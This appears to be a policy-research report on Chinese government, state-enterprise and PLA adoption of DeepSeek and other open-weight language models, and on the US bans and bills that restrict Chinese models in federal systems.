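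On February 18, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees", DeepSeek-based assistants for tasks such as processing documents and attracting investment. Beijing followed on March 4 with a tool that answers companies' questions about registration and forms. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, used DeepSeek in a chatbot, its complaints hotline and its emergency dispatch system, where the model can suggest first aid (Thome 2025, *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*).

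Some cities wanted officials to use DeepSeek for more than paperwork. In Zhengzhou, the Communist Party chief told senior officials to master models such as DeepSeek's and use them in making decisions, and the Party's local research department handed out a training manual. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* reports similar instructions in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi. According to the article, this was the first time officials had been urged to use a specific model for decisions.

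State enterprises moved just as quickly. All three big state telecom companies connected DeepSeek's models to their products in early February and offered customers computing power to run R1. By February 21, 45% of central government enterprises had deployed DeepSeek, according to figures from the research firm iFenxi, reposted by Data Thinking Notes in *How China’s State‑Owned Giants Are Accelerating AI with DeepSeek*. In *How DeepSeek AI Model is Revolutionizing China’s State Enterprises*, the same blog counted more than 100 central and local state enterprises using DeepSeek, in industries from energy to construction. They used it for scheduling, risk assessment, customer service and office work.

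The best count of local governments using DeepSeek comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. According to Thome, Zhiding found that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March.

### Announcements, trials and daily use

These counts probably mix very different levels of use. A city may announce that it has connected DeepSeek to its systems, try it in one office, or have thousands of employees using it every day, and a think tank that relies on public statements will struggle to tell which. Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025) reports that Longgang's model served more than 20,000 civil servants, but that seems to be the number with access.

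The most detailed evidence about actual use comes from *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), for which the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone interviewed people who sold DeepSeek appliances. Sellers often advertised that an application worked with their machine but did the engineering only after a customer signed. A working product generally followed about a month after the announcement. One dealer had sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of 2025 and knew of only one in real use, at a trading company that used it for customer service across hundreds of stores.

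Only one leading manufacturer told Zhao of a repeat order, for two machines at a research institute. The scarcity of repeat orders does not necessarily mean the servers were little used, because a city that bought one in March might not need another by July even if its staff used the first constantly. But the sellers' complaints are fairly credible, because sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate how useful their products are.

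Hospitals had particular trouble because an appliance might not support enough simultaneous users at a large hospital, and a small hospital's computer systems could be too outdated to connect to one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who published a translation of Zhao's article in his newsletter, ChinAI, used the title *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow* to describe the adoption. He thought many early buyers simply wanted to say they had DeepSeek.

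Officials reported much better results. In Futian, according to Xinhua, the assistants cut document review time by 90% and raised accuracy in handling public requests from 70% to 95%. Xinhua published these figures a month after the launch and did not explain how they were measured. It also credited a DeepSeek-equipped system in Linyi, Shandong, with helping companies get 3.66 billion yuan in loans. The system had already profiled more than 14,000 businesses by then, so it probably existed before DeepSeek was added, and the loan total is weak evidence of what the model contributed.

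### Who earned the money

In July 2025 a state enterprise in Guangdong invited bids for a DeepSeek appliance with a budget of 400,000 yuan. Zhao reports that the bidding document was nearly 30 pages long, but that the table describing the purchase had only six lines and did not specify a type of chip. The winner would have to supply a server, install the model and perhaps train the staff. It would not have to pay DeepSeek, which lets anyone download R1 and use it commercially for free.

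Hardware makers did very well at first. The price of an appliance with Nvidia's H20 chips rose from 1.3 million yuan to about 1.5 million in two months, although most buyers in April were still paying the lower price. In the first quarter of 2025, revenue grew 165% from a year earlier at IEIT Systems, a subsidiary of the server company Inspur, and 26% at H3C, another large supplier. Both sell many other servers, so appliances explain only part of this growth. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Lenovo shipped more than 1,000 DeepSeek machines with chips from the Chinese company MetaX, and its cheapest option cost 50,000 yuan.

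Established hardware manufacturers won business largely because they already knew the customers and were on the lists of approved suppliers that state enterprises and banks often buy from. Software companies had much less success, and one turned about 5% of inquiries into sales. Even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10–20% of their servers, so most servers were sold without the software that would have made them useful.

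The boom was short. By summer, tenders had shrunk from tens of millions of yuan to hundreds of thousands, and most came from universities, local companies and smaller cities. IEIT had also borrowed heavily to expand, almost quadrupling its short-term loans.

### A bid in Beijing, line by line

A later purchase shows that a government may spend little of its AI budget on a model. In May 2026 the city government's Beijing Big Data Center was buying support for large-model applications across the municipal government. In an itemized bid, Shouxin Cloud offered to supply the computing for 27,492,567 yuan. Most of the computing would run for eight months and the rest for six.

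| Item | Price in yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on AI chips (48,621 gigabytes) | 15,364,236 | 55.9% |
| AI computing power (212,600 teraflops) | 10,970,160 | 39.9% |
| Ordinary processors, memory and storage | 950,841 | 3.5% |
| Security services and remote access | 128,130 | 0.5% |
| Chinese operating systems, databases and middleware | 79,200 | 0.3% |
| Language model | No line | 0% |

A teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. The bid lists separate prices for the chips' memory and speed and does not include the maker's name. If each chip had 64 gigabytes of memory, Beijing would be renting about 760 chips for roughly 4,300 yuan a month each.

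The bid does not name a model either. The city could run DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba's family of models) or several others on this hardware for the same price. A developer whose weights are free to download would earn nothing from these 27 million yuan, even if every application used its model. However, this was the second package in a larger purchase, and another package may have paid for models or applications. It is also unclear whether Shouxin Cloud won.

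### No contract, no terms

A city can't threaten DeepSeek's income by dropping R1, because G is zero in the bargaining condition (G + S > C). The city also has no contract with DeepSeek in which to set requirements, so it can make demands only of the company that sells or runs the system.

A city that uses a DeepSeek model controls its own copy but has no say in what DeepSeek builds next. For many purposes, control of the copy is enough. If a city wants its assistant to refuse to reveal residents' home addresses, for example, the integrator can put a filter in front of the model or train the city's copy to refuse, without telling DeepSeek. With a closed model, the city might have to persuade the developer to make the change. DeepSeek's next model will come without the city's training, though, so the integrator will have to do that work again.

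By releasing its models' weights, DeepSeek also gives up control over how buyers use them, which is the issue Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because the Pentagon needed its agreement. A Chinese police department that has downloaded R1 needs nothing more from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek would have no practical way to detect or stop a use it disliked.

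DeepSeek could still benefit indirectly from government adoption. Wide official use is an endorsement that may attract paying customers to its online service, as well as engineers and investors. A government ban would embarrass the company and might drive away some of this business. But officials who wanted to change DeepSeek's behavior could do so more effectively through regulation and state investment than through procurement.

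Zhipu charges customers to install its models, and that business grew rapidly in 2025 despite the rush to adopt DeepSeek, perhaps because DeepSeek made such installations more popular. Zhipu's enterprise sales fell in 2026, and competition from free models may be one reason.

### Why officials moved so fast

Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that before R1, a Chinese public body that wanted a first-rate language model had to choose between foreign models and closed ones, which made adoption risky or expensive. R1 was Chinese, open and cheap to run. A 2025 report on appliances by CAICT, a state research institute, also credits DeepSeek's releases with bringing open models close to the quality of closed ones, which helped make appliances practical.

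On February 17 Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two days later, the agency that supervises central state enterprises urged them to seize the opportunity in AI. In March the government's annual work report used the term "large models" for the first time, promising to support their wide use. Longgang had made its decision before these signs of enthusiasm from central leaders, but they made it safer for everyone else to follow.

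Officials also compete with each other, and adopting DeepSeek was a quick way to look modern. Xinhua called Shenzhen the first city to announce a deployment, and Nanchang adopted the slogan "DeepSeek + government affairs". Zhao's interviewees said many buyers were thinking about their performance targets and cared mainly about having a machine. These motives explain the vague tenders and neglected software better than low cost does, since an official trying to save money would have asked how the machine would be used.

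State enterprises had a further reason to adopt DeepSeek, because Xi had been pressing them to modernize for over a decade with poor results. In a 2022 survey cited by Trivium China, only 4.5% of their executives said digital transformation was meeting expectations. A free model did not fix the weak data systems that caused this, so the enterprises with strong technical teams probably gained the most.

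### Xiamen's list of 110 uses

On March 18, 2025, the Xiamen City Data Administration published a list of 110 ways that the government of Xiamen, a port city in southeast China, wanted to use AI. The proposals came from 16 city departments and 18 district departments. Each entry lists the department, what it needs, what it hopes to achieve and whom to contact. The administration invited companies, research institutions and investors to respond.

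Most of the proposals are for mundane tasks, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments. Several, mainly from district governments, involve surveillance, including adding AI to the "Sharp Eyes" network of public cameras, analyzing video from automated drones, and predicting crime. A few recommend DeepSeek by name, according to CSET, which translated the list.

The list could influence what companies build before Xiamen spends anything. A startup that sees several departments asking for similar document checkers can develop one product and offer it to all of them. But the companies most likely to respond are those that build applications. Most of the proposals, such as helping teachers grade faster, could work with any good model, so frontier developers have little reason to train a new one for them.

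The list is also only an invitation to talk, and a department may later find that it has no budget or that the idea doesn't work. Counting all 110 proposals as AI deployments would repeat the mistake of counting press releases.

### The October 2025 guidance

On October 10, 2025, the central government tried to bring order to these deployments. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the country's main planning agency, encourages 13 kinds of use, from answering the public's questions to warning of disasters, but does not recommend any model or supplier.

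Much of the guidance is about avoiding waste. Provinces may set up shared computing and models for the governments below them, and counties and lower levels should, in principle, use these rather than build their own. Officials should also avoid duplicate projects, forced use and "digital formalism" (adopting technology for show). Longgang and Futian rank at about the county level, so the guidance seems to discourage the kind of independent project that started the rush.

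The guidance also describes models as assistants to officials and directs departments to display warnings about the models' limits. When a model serves the public, departments should check its output for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), for example by having a person review it or by comparing several models' answers. They should test systems before launch and keep secrets out of unclassified models. For common tasks, they should choose only models that the developer or provider has registered with the internet regulator.

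Two of the guidance's recommendations could give governments more leverage over developers. One is that counties share their province's models. About 30 provincial governments would then make decisions that thousands of smaller ones might otherwise make, much as the GSA negotiates for every US agency. The other is that companies build and run the systems while governments pay for what they use. A developer that ran such a service would have regular government income to lose. But a telecom company could run the same service with downloaded weights, and the developer would again earn nothing.

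The guidance is, by its own description, a basic reference and sets no penalties, so a city that has already bought its own servers can probably keep using them.

### What governments were buying by late 2026

Tenders from 2026 suggest that larger public buyers were paying more for computing power and shared platforms than for any one developer's model. Guangxi's regional information center drafted a tender with a budget of 71.96 million yuan for AI computing on the regional government's cloud. The tender's largest part, worth up to 41.94 million yuan, is described as covering chips, storage and management software, and the description doesn't name a model.

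Minhang, a district of Shanghai, issued a tender with a budget of 18.47 million yuan for a platform that will manage different kinds of hardware and route tasks to models from several sources. An office could use such a platform to send legal questions to one model and meeting notes to another, or to replace DeepSeek without buying a new system. The tender also shows that some districts were still building their own platforms after the October guidance, though the advice to counties may not apply to Minhang because Shanghai has the rank of a province.

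DeepSeek has kept a place in this market, but it no longer stands out as it did in February 2025. Alibaba Cloud's presentation on digital government (2026), posted on a Fujian provincial government site, promotes Qwen for drafting policy and for work in courts, and offers DeepSeek alongside it. This suggests that even a competitor expects government customers to ask for DeepSeek, but the presentation is a sales pitch and does not show how many courts use either model.

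Market figures are available only for companies. According to Aigazine, Qwen's share of Chinese enterprises' model use rose from 17.7% in the first half of 2025 to 32.1% in the second, while DeepSeek's rose from 10.3% to 18.4%. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 21.3%. Qwen's and DeepSeek's shares both grew by about four-fifths, so DeepSeek did not catch up with Qwen. The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan (2025) surveyed 700 corporate technology managers and found that open models such as these two were replacing closed ones in tasks like programming and data analysis. Governments may choose differently, especially if they run models on their own servers, where outside firms can't easily measure use.

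It is even harder to tell whether the systems improved government work. The October guidance directs departments to evaluate the systems' performance, but there does not seem to be an independent national assessment. A useful one would compare similar offices with and without a model, and measure both the time staff saved and the mistakes they had to correct.

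## PLA tenders for commercial language models

In February 2025, China's military, the PLA, began asking suppliers for systems built on DeepSeek's models, at about the time local governments started installing the models. Its public tenders name several commercial models but offer little evidence that the developers took part. Most known suppliers of DeepSeek-based systems are integrators, which can download a model for free and sell the finished product.

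### Counting the tenders

In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Cheung and Lau (2025) searched a procurement platform run by the PLA. They found "dozens" of documents in about six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, but gave no exact number. Reuters (2025), which saw the study early, reported that Cheung had analyzed several hundred tenders. Its reporters saw a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, but they couldn't verify all of the tenders in the study.

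Dozens of documents are a tiny share of the PLA's purchasing. Cheung and Lau estimate that the platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, so even 100 DeepSeek documents in six months would be roughly one in 45,000.

In a separate count, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), from the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and China's defense industry by late May 2025. Some references were to the same document, so the number of documents was lower. DeepSeek came up much more often than Qwen or ChatGLM, a family of models from Zhipu and Tsinghua University.

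According to Cheung and Lau, private companies won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of the Georgetown research center CSET, found a similar pattern in earlier purchases. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, they collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state enterprises or research institutions.

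State enterprises won larger contracts, however. Where the notices gave a value, their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies without reported state ownership. Those companies received only about 26% of the reported money that went to the 338 organizations. The Jamestown finding concerns the number of contracts, so there may be a similar split in their value. CSET's definition of AI also includes drones, robots and virtual reality, so its figures cover more than suppliers of language models.

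*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a later CSET study, drew on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the study identified none for a major weapons system. The requests look more like experimentation than a plan to equip the whole military.

### Six notices

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* gives more specific evidence about DeepSeek, describing several notices from 2025. The table combines three of these notices with three from Haver's study.

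| Date | Buyer | What it wanted | Model named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Research institute of a state shipbuilder | Tools to prepare documents for a science and technology intelligence model | None, but an "OpenAI interface" | Haver |
| November 2024 | Probably a PLA body | Early warning of infectious disease | None reported | Haver |
| March 2025 | Military unit in Anhui province | A simulated network for cyber training, with "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek and other models | McFaul and Bresnick |
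| April 2025 | Unnamed PLA or defense industry body | Collection, translation and analysis of internet data | None reported | Haver |
| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | PLA unit | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |

Neither source gives prices for these purchases or the security qualifications that bidders needed. Only the disease-warning notice has a reported result.

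That system was supposed to search online data for early signs of an outbreak, to supplement ordinary disease monitoring. The buyer asked for a generative AI model connected to modules for combining data and issuing warnings. The PLA's disease control center very likely supervised the project. In December 2024 the bidding results ranked Beijing Zhongke Wenge first and Beijing Tianguang Huitong second. Haver counts the purchase as intelligence work despite its medical purpose. A system that finds outbreaks in news reports could probably be adapted to find protests or troop movements.

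In the May 2025 notice, the laboratory sought 16 H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling, which probably means predicting how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. American rules prohibit exporting H100s to China without a license. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips could hold it. The other 14 would allow faster work, larger experiments or further training. The laboratory could download both models for free, so this was essentially a hardware purchase, like many of the local government tenders for DeepSeek appliances.

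The shipbuilder's notice is harder to interpret because it required the tool to work with an "OpenAI interface". Haver concludes that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology. But the institute may only have been specifying the format OpenAI uses to connect software to its models, which many other developers, including DeepSeek, also support.

### Office work, intelligence and command

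Many requests combine office work with military tasks. The PLA unit that asked for flight path analysis in August 2025 also asked for a system that could translate, answer questions and write documents. Clerks and intelligence officers could therefore use the same product.

Some requests were clearly military. McFaul and Bresnick describe one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

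Suppliers and researchers claim that their systems can already do much of this. DataExa, an integrator in Xiamen, sells a military model called Tianji. According to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a PLA joint command center used Tianji to cut the process of threat assessment, target assignment and damage assessment to eight seconds. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the university's claim. Speed is also weak evidence of the quality of the assessments.

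Some Chinese military researchers are skeptical of these models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and preferred the "more compact" V3, but warned that V3 sometimes gave unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The full versions of R1 and V3 are the same size, so the researchers may have compared different versions or been mistaken. Other evaluators complained that response times varied and that tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

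### What the tenders leave out

Public tenders exclude classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive systems. Tenders may also make private companies' role look larger than it is. Probasco and colleagues explain that the PLA published its requests partly to reach companies that had not worked with it before. State enterprises with decades of military business may get more of their work through closed channels.

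Other researchers can't easily check the CSET study's findings. The requests it examined are no longer accessible online, and it omits references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. Outsiders therefore have to trust CSET's selection and translation of the documents.

A tender also shows only what a buyer wanted. It may attract no acceptable bid, the winner may fail to deliver, or soldiers may not use the product. The local government deployments showed that an announced system may get little daily use, and outsiders have even less access to check this on a military base than in a city office.

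### American allegations about DeepSeek

In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters (2025) that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that DeepSeek provided technology services to PLA research institutions, in addition to letting the PLA use its open models. If true, this would make DeepSeek a military supplier as well as the publisher of a model that the military downloaded.

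The official gave no public evidence of such services but said that procurement records for the PLA and related organizations mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, a claim Reuters could not verify. Haver had published almost the same figure a week earlier, so the two counts may come from the same records. Those records show interest in DeepSeek's models but don't establish that the company did any work for the PLA.

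DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its privacy practices or its access to American chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not comment. In October, when the State Department repeated its allegation of military support, DeepSeek and China's defense ministry did not respond to questions about military uses of AI. A year later, responding to a US ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Chan's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). She was asked about the ban, so her answer was not a denial of the military allegation.

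The US government has not acted on the allegation as strongly as it could have. According to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026), a committee of several agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, which would require American suppliers to get a license before selling to it. As of June 2026, the administration had not yet added the company, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

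DeepSeek is also absent from the Pentagon's June 2026 list of "Chinese military companies". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime, mostly because of links to state agencies, and doesn't cite sales of language models to the PLA as a reason for listing any of them. DeepSeek's absence doesn't rule out military ties, because the list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and the Pentagon has to publish only the unclassified part.

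### What the licenses say about military use

DeepSeek's license for the original V3, released in December 2024, barred "military use in any way". But a month later the company released R1 under the MIT License, a standard open-source license that does not restrict how the software is used. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, another standard license that does not ban military use.

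The earliest PLA document naming DeepSeek in Haver's data dates from February 2025, after the company had dropped the ban for R1. The tenders therefore did not cause DeepSeek to drop it, though the company could have expected military interest. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek chose the MIT License because businesses know it and can adopt a model under it without worrying about unusual terms.

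DeepSeek's old ban on military use may have had little effect. TRS, an integrator that sells intelligence software, said it adopted a DeepSeek model in April 2024 as the basis for its own. It listed the PLA's National Defense University as a customer for an intelligence model derived from that work. DeepSeek's standard license at the time included the ban, so the sale probably violated it unless TRS had a separate agreement, though DeepSeek may never have known about the sale.

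Zhipu and Tsinghua also prohibited military use in their license for ChatGLM-6B, an early open model. In October 2024, a research academy belonging to Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied for a patent on a military model based on ChatGLM. The academy proposed training it on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, maps and other sources. Haver does not specify which version of ChatGLM the academy used, so it is unclear whether the ban applied.

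American developers have the same problem. Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities still adapted one for intelligence work. The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 notice is probably also a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could at least refuse to supply the next version of Claude. But a developer that publishes its models' weights can't withhold them from one customer without withholding them from everyone. Even if DeepSeek had kept its ban on military use, enforcing it would have required discovering the PLA's secret use and then suing the PLA.

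### Who the PLA can pressure

The PLA has considerable leverage over integrators. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company in China's coal region, won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools and is eligible for classified projects. Cheung and Lau report that a significant share of its revenue seems to come from defense contracts for AI hardware, worth tens of millions of yuan. The company builds its systems mainly with Huawei processors and advertises that the systems use domestic components. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false bidding documents.

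A ban like that could badly damage 100 Trust but would cost DeepSeek nothing directly, because it earns nothing from a downloaded model, as with the cities that installed R1. The PLA can tell the integrator which chips to use, which model to install and how to modify it.

Integrators can also change models, which makes the PLA less dependent on any one developer. DataExa's development platform for Tianji included ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an international open model. The company later applied to patent a method of training a military model from Qwen, and Tianji now supports DeepSeek.

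The PLA may have more direct influence over iFlytek, which develops its own speech and language models. iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary with continuing ties to iFlytek executives, won 20 AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, the most of any company without reported state ownership. One was for speech processing and translation. If each contract was worth $170,000, the average for such companies, the 20 would total $3.4 million, or about 0.1% of iFlytek's revenue in 2024 alone. iFlytek Digital may have won larger contracts or classified work, but the public awards don't suggest that iFlytek depends on the PLA.

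If DeepSeek provides services to PLA institutes, as the American official alleged, it could have military income to lose and staff who hear directly from officers what they want. That would give the PLA a way to influence DeepSeek's next model, but no public tender shows that the PLA has done so.

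## Bans on the rival country's models

Most American bans on Chinese models name only DeepSeek, although American companies also use models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. China doesn't seem to have published any rule that names American models, but its internet controls, data laws and purchasing preferences keep them out of government offices. The leading American developers also refuse to sell in China. Both governments find open-weight models the hardest to exclude, because an office can run one without buying anything from its developer.

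### The first American bans

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, the US Navy told its personnel not to use the company's models for any purpose. NASA blocked DeepSeek on its systems the same month, and in March parts of the Commerce Department told staff to keep it off government devices. Each agency acted on its own, so employees at one agency could use a service that another had banned.

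State governments moved just as quickly. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices on January 31, along with several Chinese social media apps. New York and Virginia followed in February. The governors were mainly worried about an app that sends data to China. Virginia's order, for example, bars state employees from using the DeepSeek app on state devices or networks. It is less clear whether such an order would stop a state university from downloading R1 and running it on its own server.

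### What Congress prohibited

Congress turned the Pentagon's restrictions into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Several summaries make the act's ban sound much broader than it is. The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describe Section 1532 as prohibiting the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

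The law, whose text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the defense secretary 30 days to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer supports or owns at least 20% of. For other developers based in the four countries, the secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove models he finds to be a national security risk. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are in this second group, so the law alone does not ban their models.

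Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but they can still use it in unrelated business. This is milder than the ban Hegseth announced on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, an American company. The secretary can waive the DeepSeek ban case by case for scientific research, security testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or mission-critical work.

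The law has no exception for models that run on American servers. A contractor that downloads R1 and runs it in the United States is still using AI that DeepSeek developed. A separate Senate bill, S. 765, is narrower. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it would cover the DeepSeek application and successor services from High Flyer or a company High Flyer owns. It arguably would not cover a copy of the weights that an American cloud company hosts.

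### The 2026 order for civilian agencies

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended the ban to civilian agencies on July 24, 2026, but did not publish the order until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the 2018 law that also gave the Pentagon one of its grounds for excluding Anthropic.

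A DHS order requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products immediately, according to the AI news site Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the defense act does not mention. The order does not cover the agencies' national security systems. It also does not bind private companies or individuals, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out.

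An agency had 60 days to ask for an exception and had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function. Counted from July 24, that period ended on September 22, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Unlike the defense act, the order does not seem to single out research. A civilian laboratory that wants to test a DeepSeek model for hidden flaws on its own systems would therefore probably need approval.

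| Measure | Date | Who it would bind | Chinese AI covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy, NASA and Commerce restrictions | January–March 2025 | Each agency's staff | DeepSeek | Federal measures now overlap with them |
| Texas, New York and Virginia orders | January–February 2025 | State employees | DeepSeek, and other apps in Texas | Issued by governors |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | Federal agencies | AI from China and three other countries | Bill |
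| Defense act, Section 1532 | December 2025 | Pentagon and its contractors | DeepSeek and High Flyer; others at the secretary's discretion | Law |
| Defense act, Section 6604 | December 2025 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek | Law |
| DHS order | July 2026 | Civilian agencies | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its models | In force |
| House committees' proposal | November 2026 | Federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure | All Chinese-developed models | Recommendation |

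### Proposals to cover more companies

U.S. Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *No Adversarial AI Act* in June 2025. The bill would cover more than DeepSeek. A federal council would list AI from the four countries and update the list at least every 180 days, and the White House would publish it. Agencies would then have to "review and consider" removing the listed AI. They could keep a product for research, testing, counterterrorism or critical work if they notified the White House budget office and Congress.

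Under the bill, an agency could consider removing a model and decide to keep it, so the bill is not a direct ban despite its name. The House version was still in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4142 (119th) Bill Overview*.

The Trump administration also considered ways to discourage private use of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of Axios' reporting, says that in July officials were considering purchasing restrictions, regulatory pressure and security warnings instead of an outright ban. In September, lawmakers took up a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

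The broadest proposal came on November 20 from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. Their chairmen want to bar all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. Congress may also use the next defense act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version by mid-October.

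### How China keeps American models out

Suppose a district office in Hangzhou wants to use ChatGPT to sort residents' complaints. China's internet filters block the service. Article 36 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires state bodies to store in mainland China the personal information they handle, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Government Procurement Law's preference for domestic services would also rule out ChatGPT, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all offer models that can sort complaints.

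China's 2023 rules on generative AI add another barrier. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow the state's content rules. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can have foreign services blocked if they break these rules. No leading American developer seems to have registered a model of its own.

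The 2023 rules exempt organizations that use a model internally without offering it to the public. The October 2025 guidance is more relevant to an office's internal work. It advises choosing registered models, but this advice is not enforced.

These rules have a gap for American open-weight models. The Hangzhou office could download one of Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's gpt-oss and run it on a server in the building. Residents' data would stay in China, the internet filters wouldn't affect a local copy, and the office wouldn't be buying a foreign service. The only obstacles would be the guidance and the official's political caution, unless the government has issued an unpublished order like the one reported for state enterprises.

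American developers also restrict Chinese access to their own models. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who were using its API anyway. Google does not offer Gemini there either. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, even those operating outside China. Anthropic says it had already given up revenue by cutting off such customers, which suggests that demand existed.

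Chinese purchasing rules explain very little of American developers' absence from China. OpenAI excluded the country when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months before China's generative AI rules took effect. Even if Beijing dropped its preference for domestic suppliers, Chinese government offices still couldn't buy ChatGPT.

### An American product built on a Chinese model

Cursor is a popular American programming tool made by Anysphere. Its flagship model, Composer 2, is a modified version of an open-weight model from Moonshot, a Beijing company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model.

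None of the DeepSeek bans would prevent a federal agency's programmers from using Composer 2. Section 1532 applies automatically only to DeepSeek and High Flyer, and the DHS order covers only products built on DeepSeek's work.

The defense secretary could issue guidance against Moonshot's models under Section 1532, but it might not cover Composer 2, which Anysphere built on a Moonshot model. The section applies to AI "developed by" a Chinese company. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that Moonshot developed most of Composer 2, but Anysphere could respond that it developed the finished model. The No Adversarial AI Act has a similar weakness because it tells agencies to consider removing AI "provided by" a listed foreign entity, and Anysphere is American. The foreign-control rules in the GSA's contract clause might cover Composer 2.

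In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions China censors. The DHS order almost certainly covers products that use R1 1776. Section 1532 probably does too, since DeepSeek developed most of the model, but Congress may have meant the law's reference to "successor" AI to cover only DeepSeek's own later models.

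Models can also inherit behavior without sharing weights. An American company could train its own model to imitate R1's answers, and the product would contain nothing that DeepSeek had released. It is unclear whether DHS would count that as using a "DeepSeek implementation". Section 1532 does cover the Llama models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, because DeepSeek developed them, even though they started from American weights.

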